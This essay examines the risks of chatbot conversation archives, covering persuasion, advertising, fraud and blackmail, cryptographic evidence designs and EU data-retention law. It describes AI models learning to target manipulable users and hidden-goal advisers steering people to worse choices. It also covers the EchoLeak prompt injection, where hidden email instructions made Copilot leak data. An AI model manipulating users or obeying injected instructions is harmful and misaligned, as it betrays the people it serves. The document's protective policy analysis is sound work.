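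Engineers are already designing persuasive systems that adjust over time. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that sells insurance to invented customers over several simulated years. It stores a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, the concessions made and which strategies worked. Before each reply, it retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from these records. The method would transfer easily to a real archive, but tests on invented customers can't show how real people would respond.

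An AI system can also learn to target people without anyone planning it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites experiments by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to earn positive feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. If a companion app rewards its model for long conversations or high ratings, this kind of learned targeting is a more realistic concern than an employee deciding to exploit Marta.

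### Why the results differ

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If the shifts in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points, but only about 700 in each group for a difference of three points. Small studies will usually miss an effect the size of the one in the British experiments, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it.

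Studies also use different kinds of personal information. A person's age and party reveal little about why they hold a particular opinion. Their own explanation reveals more, and a heart-rate signal provides a different kind of information. Researchers also measure different outcomes, such as whether people rate a message as persuasive, change their minds or give money, and people may do one without doing the others.

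An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If knowing about a recent bereavement made a message ten points more effective for 2% of recipients and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be only 0.2 points. A seller who could identify those people could target them and get the full ten-point gain. The experiments on political opinions mostly tested ordinary views among the general public, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

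None of these experiments gave a persuader a real archive covering months or years and had it target a vulnerability the person had revealed. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* notes that earlier research had not measured whether a model exploits a disclosed vulnerability when a third party sets its goal.

For a direct test, researchers could recruit people willing to donate their chat histories, as more than a thousand did for Zaman and Garimella. The same model would then try to persuade them using no personal information, a short survey or their full history. Researchers would measure what people did as well as what they said, and check again months later. They could ethically test whether the history helps persuade people to do something harmless or beneficial, such as exercising more, but not whether it helps push a grieving person into a bad purchase. This would leave some doubt about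 manipulation, because people may resist a harmful suggestion more strongly than a helpful one.

### Advertising in chatbots

A company that runs both a chatbot and an advertising system can infer an interest from a chat, choose an advertisement and when to show it, show it, record whether the user clicks, and adjust what it shows next. It can do all this without giving anyone else the conversations.

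Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to select posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Users elsewhere could adjust their advertising preferences but had no simple way to opt out other than not using the assistant.

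OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. OpenAI could select advertisements using the current conversation and, unless the user turned personalisation off, past chats and memories. Advertisers would receive totals such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI said it would not show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

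These exclusions would cover Marta's questions about her thyroid tablets, but perhaps not a conversation about feeling tired and wanting more energy. Software has to classify the subject of that conversation, and a supplement seller would want to advertise beside it. The seller would learn her name only if she clicked and bought something, but the advertisement could still reach her when she was most likely to respond.

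The best-known field evidence on psychological advertising predates chatbots. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook advertisements for beauty products to about 3.1 million women, using likes to target extraverts and introverts. Women were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their personality. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The women made only 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women reached, so even a large relative gain changed very few decisions.

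A chatbot that recommends a product can do more than an advertisement beside its answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares the two in an experiment with books, where the chatbot either lists sponsored titles first with neutral descriptions or encourages people to choose them. The chatbot doesn't need a customer's history to do either.

Other evidence suggests that active encouragement can strongly influence people's choices. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people would choose an inferior option five- to eightfold. If 20% would otherwise have chosen it, 56% to 67% would do so with such an adviser. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. On present evidence, OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of the answers therefore matters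 more than its rules on selecting advertisements.

### Fraud and blackmail

A fraudster does not need a psychological profile, such as a measure of the victim's extraversion. The archive contains facts that only a few people should know, and a stranger can use one of them to seem genuine. Someone who stole Marta's companion-app history could write to her pretending to be her sister, mention their quarrel at Easter and ask for money to visit and make peace. Because the sisters no longer speak, Marta might not ring to check.

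Experiments on phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get a click or a password, give some idea of how much personal information strengthens persuasion. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 101 volunteers. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked a link. The share was 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after searching the web for information about the recipient, the same as for emails by human experts. The personalised emails were also better written than the generic ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the personal facts. Clicking a link is also a much smaller commitment than making a bank transfer.

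The information in that study was public. A chat history would add private facts, which are more convincing as proof of identity because a stranger is less likely to know them. It would also reveal when someone is waiting for a test result, a visa or a refund, so a fraudster could send a false message when the person expected a real one. It is unknown whether criminals have used stolen chatbot histories in this way, because victims may never learn where the fraudster got the information.

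Blackmail relies on a threat, so the blackmailer doesn't have to change the victim's other beliefs. He needs a secret, proof that he has it and a credible way to expose it. One sentence in the victim's own words can supply both the secret and the proof. Marta might ignore a message claiming to know that she is neurotic, but not one that quotes what she wrote about her husband and threatens to send it to him.

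Most people may refuse to pay a blackmailer, as nearly all of Vastaamo's patients did. But those patients all received much the same demand. With a language model, a blackmailer could write a different demand for each victim, naming the person the victim would least want to know and asking for a sum the victim could afford. The blackmailer could rely on facts the victims had stated outright, rather than on the uncertain inferences about personality that the persuasion experiments depend on.

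## Ways to keep evidence without keeping a readable archive

A regulator investigating Marta's companion app needs her words and proof that they are genuine, but the company can provide both without keeping two years of her conversations. Some designs leave the text with her and let her prove what it says. Others encrypt the text so that no single party can read it, and others keep only statistics. Each design loses some evidence or fails to prevent some of the harm.

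### A signed transcript that the user keeps

The most direct design relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a message without revealing it. A computer makes the code by running the message through a hash function, written H, which turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. Anyone with the same text can repeat the calculation and get the same code. Changing one letter gives a completely different code, and there is no practical way to recover the text from its code.

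For turn *i* of a conversation, the provider takes the message mᵢ, which may be Marta's or the app's, picks a random value rᵢ and computes

cᵢ = H(rᵢ, mᵢ)

Without the random value, a thief who had the code for a short message could run thousands of guesses, such as "yes" or "no", through H until one matched. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the message, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find two different messages that fit the same code.

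The provider then chains the codes together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, timeᵢ)

The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, and each hᵢ depends on everything before it. The provider signs hᵢ, and anyone can check the signature with the provider's public key. The provider sends the random value, the time and the signature to Marta's device, then deletes its own copies of the text and the random value.

Suppose in turn 1 Marta describes a quarrel with her sister and mentions her husband's affair. In turn 2 the app replies that she would be better off without her sister, and in turn 3 Marta writes about her health. She wants to prove to the regulator that the app sent turn 2 and keep the other two turns private.

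| Turn | What Marta hands over | What the regulator computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ and the time | h₁ = H(h₀, c₁, time₁) |
| 2 | The text m₂, the random value r₂ and the time | c₂ = H(r₂, m₂), then h₂ = H(h₁, c₂, time₂) |
| 3 | c₃, the time and the provider's signature on h₃ | h₃ = H(h₂, c₃, time₃), then checks the signature |

If the signature matches the regulator's h₃, m₂ is the text the provider committed to. The regulator also learns that there were three turns and when they took place, but not what Marta wrote in turns 1 and 3.

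If someone omitted turn 2 and presented turns 1 and 3 as consecutive, the regulator would compute H(h₁, c₃, time₃). The provider computed H(h₂, c₃, time₃), so the signature would not match. Marta can therefore hide the content of a turn but not that it took place.

The end of the conversation needs separate protection, because Marta could hand over a valid signature on h₂ and leave out turn 3. The provider can guard against this by keeping the latest code and the number of turns, which take up a few dozen bytes and contain none of the text. Detecting a missing conversation requires a similar code for the whole account.

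The record also has to cover any instructions, saved memories or search results that the company adds to Marta's message before the model receives it. *AEX* (2026) proposes separate commitments to the request the user's software sent, the request the system finally ran and the output. The commitment to the final request is optional in AEX, but Marta's regulator would need both that commitment and the text it commits to. The company's standing instructions and model versions contain little information about any user, so the company could keep them for years with almost no harm to Marta's privacy.

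### What it would take to build

As Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT*, current chatbot platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when. Their prototype commits to each question together with its answer, the model's settings and the time. Users can edit a question or ask for another answer, so the prototype gives each resulting branch its own chain. It then combines all the branches and conversations into one code for the account, which both the user and the provider sign. If the user deletes a conversation, the prototype replaces its code with a new one computed from the old code and the time of deletion, so an investigator can see that something was deleted and when.

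In VCT, unlike the design above, the provider keeps the text. To share a passage, the user gets proofs from the provider, and both sign a new chain made of the chosen exchanges. A provider that Marta was suing might refuse to sign. The new chain would reveal any later change to the chosen exchanges, but it does not appear to show what she left out between them. If Marta kept the text and all the codes on her own device, she would not need the provider's help, and the gaps would be visible.

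Keeping this evidence takes little computing time or storage. With about 21 KB of text in each exchange, the prototype took around 9 milliseconds to record a change and added 0.9% to storage. These tests used an account with 20 conversations and left out network delays. A user-held version with the same kinds of code would need about 160 bytes per turn, or 3.2 MB for 20,000 turns, about the size of one phone photograph.

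Redesigning the service would have more drawbacks. A chatbot needs earlier messages to continue a conversation, so Marta's device would have to send them back each time. The company would also have to move her saved memories to the device; otherwise, it would delete the transcript but keep a profile drawn from it. It would lose training data and transcripts it might need for its legal defense, such as those OpenAI is using in the Raine case.

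This design makes Marta's phone the only place where the whole history is readable. A thief who breaks into the company finds no transcripts, and police have to get them from her. But a violent partner who knows her passcode could read the history, and an opponent in a lawsuit could still demand it from her.

### Message franking, the precedent in encrypted messengers

Messaging companies faced a similar problem when they introduced end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. If someone reports a threat, the platform has no readable copy to compare with the report. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes a solution called message franking:

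1. The sender's device puts a random value N in the message M and computes a tag, T = HMAC(N, M). HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key, which here is N.
2. The device sends T to Facebook with the encrypted message.
3. Facebook computes a second tag with its own secret key K: R = HMAC(K, T, context). The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time.
4. The recipient's device decrypts the message and checks T. If T is wrong, the device discards the message without displaying it.
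5. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and then R.

If R matches, the reported message did pass through Facebook. The text is stored on the users' devices, and Facebook can read only messages that someone reports. *Outside Looking In* (2022), an analysis of moderation in encrypted services, argues that this is compatible with private conversation because a participant chooses to reveal the message. It adds that not every encrypted service offers franking.

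Only Facebook can check R, because only Facebook knows K. This deliberately prevents outsiders from using the tag to prove that a leaked message is genuine. It would work poorly for Marta, because the company under investigation would hold the key. A public signature would solve her problem, but a blackmailer could also use it to prove that stolen text is real. A possible compromise is a proof that only a chosen authority can check, and cryptographers have already built franking schemes with an independent moderator.

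*Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, 2017) generalised Facebook's scheme and proposed a faster one. Researchers later found a flaw in Facebook's original design that let a sender deliver an attachment the recipient could not successfully report. A chatbot could have a similar flaw if its app displayed a reply without checking the commitment. Facebook assumes that the app on each device works as designed, but a chatbot company usually both writes the app and runs the model. Marta would need checking software from someone else, or at least software that outsiders can inspect.

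Facebook's tags authenticate one message at a time, so a user reporting a message can leave out the ones around it. Namavari and Ristenpart give the example of a remark that, on its own, looks like mockery of someone's loss but was a reply to an earlier message. In their scheme, the platform counts the messages each person sends and receives and puts the counts in its tags. If a report contains a person's fourth and seventh messages, the moderator can see that two are missing between them. Users can redact a message by withholding the key that opens its commitment. The platform needs only four counters per two-person conversation, but even that is awkward across billions of conversations. The paper therefore also describes a version in which users' devices store the counts.

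Messenger has offered encrypted storage as well as encrypted delivery since December 2023. Meta's *Building End-to-End Security for Messenger* (2023) explains that the company stores message history on its servers, but only keys the user controls can open it. Users regain access with a six-digit PIN or a key saved in Google Drive or iCloud, according to Meta's *End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2024). Meta (2026) adds that a device the user has removed cannot read new messages, but cautions that the real system may differ in places from the published design. A chatbot provider could store Marta's transcript the same way, so she would not lose it if she lost her phone.

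The comparison is limited because Messenger can deliver a message without access to its text, but a chatbot has to process the text to answer. Encrypted storage protects Marta's words only after the reply, and only if the provider deletes its readable copy.

### Splitting the key

Another design stores the encrypted transcript with the provider and splits the key among several parties. In Shamir's method, from 1979, the key is a number *s*. The user's device picks a random number *a* and calculates points on the line

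f(x) = s + ax

One party receives f(1), another f(2) and a third f(3), where f(x) = *s* + *a*x and *s* is the key. If *s* is 7 and *a* is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. Any two parties can recover the key. The first two, for example, can calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. One share is not enough, because a line through a single point can have any value of *s*. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

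Marta could hold one share of the decryption key, an independent ombudsman another and a court registry the third. She and the ombudsman could open the file after a complaint, and the ombudsman and the registry could open it if she had died. The provider would have the encrypted file but no share of the key. Signed commitments would still be necessary, because otherwise the provider could encrypt an altered transcript undetected.

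If each party faces the earlier illustrative risk of 1% a year, independent of the others, a thief has about a 2.6% chance of collecting two of the three shares over ten years, compared with about 10% for a whole key held by one custodian. If the parties replace all the shares every year so that old ones stop working, the thief's chance falls to about 0.3%. The thief would also need the encrypted file.

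These figures assume honest parties and don't cover what happens after a lawful opening, when the investigator has a readable copy. A separate key for each month would at least prevent investigators looking into March from reading the rest of the year.

A more ordinary danger is that someone loses a share. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members invented much of this technology, had to repeat an election because one of three trustees had lost his share of the key and the system required all three. The association required only two shares for the new vote.

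### Processing in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a hash of the program. Before Marta's device sends anything, it can compare that hash with the hash of a version outsiders have inspected.

Several companies already use such hardware for AI. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and in 2025 WhatsApp introduced Private Processing and Google introduced Private AI Compute. Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, found in 2024 that it slowed typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%.

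Apple designed its system to keep nothing after the reply, so it leaves an investigator no text either. To support accountability, the protected program would have to do more, such as issue signed commitments. It could also analyse encrypted histories and release only an answer. With Marta's consent, a regulator might ask how often each month her companion app discouraged her from contacting her family. The program could return 24 monthly counts without anyone reading what she wrote about her marriage. But the answers to enough narrow questions could reveal almost as much as the text, so someone has to limit the questions. An automated count can also be wrong. The model that Chu and colleagues used, for example, missed most of the referrals.

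In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. An outside thief would seldom have both, but the company that runs the servers does. The hardware therefore protects Marta better from a careless employee than from a company determined to read her text.

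### Statistics from conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, produces statistics about conversations without giving analysts the text. Claude extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations and drops groups with too few users. Claude summarizes each remaining group, and a model checks the summaries for private information. Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Its safety staff have used Clio to find networks of accounts that produced spam.

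Clio's protection depends on a model following instructions and on the minimum group size. An attacker who knew something about Marta might get round the minimum by creating many accounts with conversations like hers. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee against this kind of attack. Roughly, it requires that for any possible result,

P(result with Marta's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

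and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 1, including her data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. In 2025 researchers at Google presented Urania, which groups conversations under such a guarantee, selects keywords with noisy counts, and has a model write the summaries from the keywords without seeing the conversations.

A privacy guarantee that covers each conversation separately can fail heavy users. If ε is 0.1 per conversation, the combined ε for someone with 500 conversations can reach 50, which provides no useful protection. A system meant to protect people like Marta has to treat everything from one person as a single contribution.

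The noise need not ruin the answer to a question chosen in advance. If each person can change a count by at most one and ε is 1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. A rise from 100 to 300 affected users would be obvious. It would be much harder to find a pattern that nobody had thought to ask about and that affected only a dozen people.

A company could compute such counts every month and then delete the conversations. After two years, the regulator could see whether the companion app had begun to discourage family contact after a particular update. This is useful evidence about the product, but it cannot show what happened to Marta. The company under investigation runs the analysis, so a regulator would have to set some of the questions and test the software on conversations with known answers.

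### Short retention and graded access

A simpler design, close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend, keeps readable text for perhaps 30 days, and longer only after a complaint. Messenger's disappearing messages work like this on a small scale. Facebook explains that the device deletes the text slightly after it vanishes from the screen, so that the recipient can still report abuse. In US criminal cases, the government can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, with a renewal, while it seeks a warrant.

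Deleting conversations after a month unless a complaint puts them on hold would take little new work, because companies already run deletion schedules and legal holds. But Marta's complaint would save only the last month of her conversations. The provider, and anyone who breaks into its systems, can read the text that remains. A hold could also increase her exposure, because it singles out her account and keeps it readable for as long as the dispute lasts.

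Graded access limits what an investigator reads, not what a company stores. It might have four levels:

1. Counts and dates, with no text.
2. A sample of conversations with names removed.
3. All conversations from a disputed period.
4. The full history, linked across providers.

An investigator would have to give a stronger reason at each level. Small samples can be informative. If the companion app had discouraged family contact in 5% of Marta's conversations, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one example. Two such samples, from the beginning and end of the two years, could reveal a large change in the app, but they could easily miss the conversation that mattered most to her.

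Technical designs can enforce or undermine these limits. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, describes some reporting schemes in which revealing one message exposes the whole session, and others that let the victim choose which messages to reveal. Repeated access is also difficult to control, because an investigator who asks for a different week each time will eventually have the whole year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what AI agents may do. It also finds that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable, limited to what the user authorised and open to challenge afterwards.

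Graded access is easy to write into a policy, but it requires a record of every access and staff to judge requests. It does not restrict a thief who copies the files, so it mainly protects people from investigators who read too much.

### Five hard cases

Marta's regulator might have to work without the text of her conversations, her consent or even a complaint from her. The table shows each design as if it were the only one in use.

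| Design | The user deletes the text | The user has died | The user does not know | Three providers | A court orders logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-held signed transcript | Codes remain, but no content | Works if someone can unlock the copy | Evidence survives, but nobody looks | The user can join the records | The provider can log new text |
| Split key | Recoverable if the encrypted file and two shares remain | Other parties can open it | Someone still has to ask | All three must use compatible keys | The court can also order parties to open old text |
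| Secure hardware | Depends on whether an encrypted copy remains | Depends on who may authorise a question | Can run checks without a complaint | Needs a shared program and matching identities | The provider must change the program, which a device can detect |
| Statistics | Earlier totals remain | Earlier totals remain | Can reveal a pattern | Separate totals cannot trace one person | The provider can log the text it analyses |
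| Short retention with a hold | Works only if the hold comes first | The family must act in time | The text usually expires | Needs three holds at once | The order can turn the buffer into an archive |
| Graded access | Adds nothing once the text is gone | Rules can name a decision-maker | Low levels can serve for screening | Linking can require the highest level | The court can override the levels |

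Deleting a transcript gives people control over their words but can destroy valuable evidence. A user may delete one because she is ashamed of it, or because the app advised her to. A delay of perhaps 30 days before permanent deletion would give her time to change her mind. Secretly keeping a copy after that would preserve the evidence but break the promise to delete it, and people who found out would have less reason to trust any deletion button.

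Encryption can lock out a dead user's family as effectively as it locks out a thief. Apple and Google already let people name someone who can receive parts of their account after death. A companion app could offer the same option at sign-up, with separate choices for relatives and investigators. Many users would never choose, so the default would apply in most cases. After a suspicious death, requiring an independent party to approve access would be better than giving everything to the next of kin, who may be the people the user was writing about.

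Users who don't know they were manipulated are the hardest to help, because most of these designs rely on a complaint to start the process. Statistics could start it instead. If monthly counts showed that one version of the companion app had urged many users to break with their families, a regulator could require the company to notify everyone who had used that version. Marta could then search her own transcript and decide whether to come forward. The company would need a record of which accounts used which version and when, but not of what anyone said. A subtle effect on very few people might still go unnoticed.

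With three providers, the user's own device is the safest place to join the records. Signed times would put the companion app, the chatbot and the shopping agent on one timeline, to the extent that the companies' clocks agree. *AEX* could follow one request through several services, but Marta typed separately to systems that did not know about each other. If she gave all three the same permanent identifier, thieves could use it to match stolen files. Her device could instead derive a different one for each provider from a secret:

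IDₐ = H(secret, provider A)

The providers couldn't match these codes, but Marta could show the regulator that all three belong to her. Her name, address or email would still link the records if she had given it to more than one company.

The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI shows how a court can override a provider's promise to delete conversations. A provider that can read messages as they arrive can obey an order to start saving them. If Marta's provider had deleted everything until then, the court could reach only the conversations she had after the order. Secure hardware makes such an order harder to carry out secretly, because a program altered to save text would have a different hash and Marta's device could refuse to connect to it. That protection depends on who controls the device's software, and a government can also press a company to withdraw the protected service. In February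 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in the UK, after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data.

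## Weighing the hazard against the value of the records

Each of those designs involves a trade-off, so a lawmaker who wants to hold AI companies to account still has to decide how much conversation data they must keep and for how long. Researchers and campaigners disagree about this partly because some worry that investigators will find the logs deleted, while others worry that thieves or prosecutors will get hold of them.

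### What each side wants companies to keep

Ezell and colleagues come closest to proposing complete logging by default, although they limit it to an initial period that companies could extend. Their best argument is that a summary may leave out the detail that explains an incident. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices do not establish whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those failures may need different fixes, and investigators would need the internal logs to tell them apart.

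Complete logs are useful only if someone can analyse and trust them. Ezell and colleagues concede that no secure system exists for passing such sensitive material to outside investigators, and that regulators may lack the expertise to use it. People also tamper with records. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners, 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described staff who altered data in bulk to meet their targets, then changed it back after the audit. But 50 said record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better, so requiring logs might prevent some harm even if nobody read them.

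At the other end, EFF wants companies to minimise the data that police can reach. It predicts that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually ask for it, and litigants did so in the copyright case against OpenAI. Unlike any access rule, deletion also works equally well against thieves, courts and whoever buys the company. But EFF is writing about police access and does not explain how someone in Marta's position could prove her case once the company had deleted the conversations.

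Chan and colleagues take a position between these two and would scale the detail of a log to the risk of the activity. *When Agents Act Unwatched* goes further and explicitly rejects "maximal logging". It examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described a record of what the agent did, but only six clearly placed a check before a consequential action, two explained how to repair a mistake, and one gave people a way to challenge an action. More logging would therefore add to what the field already documents best. One person did the main coding, and the counts don't show how common these controls are in practice, because companies may have controls they do not publish.

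The paper proposes setting retention periods by type of action and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. This works well for Marta's shopping agent, where a purchase is a distinct event with a price and a date, but badly for her companion app, because no single reply about her sister would look consequential enough to keep for two years.

In their workshop report, Jenkins and colleagues call the conflict between accountability and surveillance a traceability paradox. They also imagine an AI agent that monitors the devices in a home. Someone has to monitor that agent too, and others may later use the resulting records for their own purposes. They propose separate retention rules for routine conversations and regulatory evidence. They also propose testing any logging system by whether developers, regulators, users and courts can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without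 seeing irrelevant personal information.

This is a better standard than completeness, but it is hardest to apply to cumulative influence. Most of a user's history is irrelevant to finding out which file an agent leaked, but almost anything Marta wrote about her family could be relevant to what turned her against her sister, and nobody can separate that evidence from routine conversation until her views have changed.

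### Arguments about deletion and access

A six-month logging duty would matter a great deal to people who delete their chats, because they are probably most likely to delete what they least want others to read. Under the main chatbots' default rules, it would change nothing for someone who never deletes a chat. Supporters can argue that the duty would add little risk, because companies already hold most of the conversations. A duty to link accounts, however, would create a file that no company has now.

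The argument also weakens the case for a general duty to keep conversations. If a company already has them, an investigator can order it to preserve them when a complaint arrives, without a rule covering everyone. A general duty adds evidence mainly where conversations would otherwise be deleted, which is also where it adds most of the risk.

Leaving the records with private companies does not solve the problem of government access. *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a law-journal article on the EU's first major ruling about data retention, draws this lesson for the United States, where politicians were debating whether phone companies, instead of the National Security Agency, should hold the country's call records. In the European case, companies held the data, and the judges still found a serious interference with privacy.

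A second argument for long retention is that deletion protects the manipulator, and a company could choose a short retention period to get that protection. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but this seldom helps if routine deletion has already removed the records by then.

The best answer is to let users hold the evidence, as transcripts that the provider has signed. A company that was manipulating people would be unlikely to sign these voluntarily, so the law would still have to require companies to hand over records, but not to store them. Users who suspect nothing would also need a prompt to check their transcripts, such as a notice based on statistics.

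Some people would accept the archive and rely on strict rules about who can open it. Such rules, like Anthropic's limits on employees' access, can prevent a good deal of casual misuse, but they can change while the records still exist, as they did when a court overrode deletions by OpenAI's users. Some changes favour users, as the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling did for location data. Such changes matter more the longer records are kept. A six-month log will usually expire under the rules that applied when the user wrote it, but a ten-year archive will last through at least two US presidential elections, which could lead to different rules.

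### How the EU's Court of Justice weighed a similar duty

For more than a decade, the EU's Court of Justice has faced the similar question of whether a government can make companies keep everyone's phone and internet records because investigators may later need some of them. The Court asks whether the measure can help achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether something less intrusive would do (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion (proportionality in the narrow sense).

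The first case concerned a 2006 directive that made telecommunications companies keep data on all electronic communications for between six months and two years (Irish Human Rights Commission, *IHRC welcomes Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on telecommunications*). The data included who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said (The Drum, 2014).

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, decided in April 2014, the Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help, but it struck the directive down for going beyond what was strictly necessary. According to McGuireWoods' *The Court of Justice of the EU Declares Invalid the Data Retention* (2014), the directive's faults included covering every person and every means of communication without exception and setting no objective limit on who could see the data. The Court also objected that the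 retention period did not depend on how useful the data was and that companies could store the data outside the EU.

In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court applied the same reasoning to national laws in Sweden and the UK. It ruled that governments cannot require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime, though they can require it for particular people or places.

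In 2022 the Court again ruled out general retention, in a case where the records had been valuable. Graham Dwyer had received a life sentence for murder in 2015 and was challenging the prosecution's use of phone data, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. The Court also said that national judges could not delay the effect of striking down a general retention law, as IEU Monitoring reports. Dwyer still lost his final appeal in 2024, because breaking the retention rules did not automatically exclude the evidence. The lesson for Marta's regulator is that the usefulness of one person's record does not justify keeping everyone's.

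The Court set out most of the exceptions to the prohibition in *La Quadrature du Net* in October 2020, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. A government facing a genuine and serious threat to national security can order general retention for a limited time. The 2022 ruling confirmed that, to fight serious crime, governments can require companies to keep customers' identities and the internet addresses people connect from, Debrecen Sun reports.

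On 30 April 2024 the Court relaxed its position again, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. A French authority was using internet addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted works. Unlike the earlier cases, this one did not concern serious crime or national security (Rojszczak, 2024, *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements*). The Court nevertheless allowed general retention of internet addresses for fighting any kind of crime, on strict conditions. Companies must separate identities, addresses, and traffic and location data in a "genuinely watertight" way (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) and retain them no longer than strictly necessary. The arrangements must rule out building a detailed profile of anyone. A court or an independent body must give approval before the French authority links a repeat offender's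 identity to the titles of the works.

Within ten years, the Court went from striking down a law aimed at serious crime to allowing a narrower kind of retention for copyright offences. heise online's *Copyright infringements* describes the 2024 ruling as a significant extension of what governments can require companies to log. In April 2025, EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* reported that the European Commission was expected to propose new retention rules in 2026. These developments support the worry that access rules change, although the Court attached safeguards to each exception.

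A central archive of linked AI conversations would almost certainly fail these tests. It would cover every user, whether or not their chatbot had done anything wrong. If it kept records for ten years, it would hold them five times as long as the 2006 directive allowed. It would also deliberately link records that the Court wants kept separate.

Separate six-month logs would avoid the linking, but they would still cover everyone. They would have a better chance of passing if the law limited them to riskier services, such as companion apps for teenagers or products that had drawn many complaints. User-held transcripts would probably pass. They would also make the other two options harder to justify as necessary, because a government would have to show that user-held transcripts provide much less evidence.

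### Where the comparison with phone records fails

Archives of AI conversations are more intrusive than phone records because they include what people said. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because it did not give access to content. A year later, in *Schrems*, the Court said that a law giving authorities general access to content would violate that essence, and no public aim can justify such a violation. An archive that a company stores and an investigator can open only with approval is less extreme than general access, but it is closer to it than any phone record is.

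In another respect, the comparison makes AI records look worse than they are. Police mostly wanted phone records as evidence against the people the records described, whereas Marta's regulator wants evidence against a company on her behalf. She can agree or refuse, and a retention duty she can switch off interferes with her privacy much less than one she cannot escape. Police could never make retention optional for suspects or leave them with the only copy of the evidence.

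The legal basis would also differ. Apart from the 2014 case, these rulings rest largely on an EU directive that protects communications carried over a network, but a chatbot is a party to the conversation, not its carrier. A court would more likely start from the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also require proportionality. The retention rulings also don't stop an AI company from keeping conversations for its own purposes, which the GDPR regulates separately.

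### Whether people confide less

A record can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. According to Law and Pluralism, the Court recognised in 2014 that keeping and using people's data without telling them is likely to make them feel they are under constant surveillance. EFF warns that people would hold back from seeking help, but gives no figures.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025). In this experiment, 127 Americans each talked to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and relationships. The chatbot told half of them that it was a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation. It told the others that it was a companion that would remember, and on the second day it showed them the first day's chat.

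People rated their comfort discussing loneliness and relationships at 5.98 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.54 with the companion. Almost all of the difference came from people who discussed these topics on the first day. Those who had talked about hobbies first were about equally comfortable with either chatbot and more eager to continue with the companion. The two groups did not differ detectably in how honest they said they had been. People wrote an average of 86 words about their relationships to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

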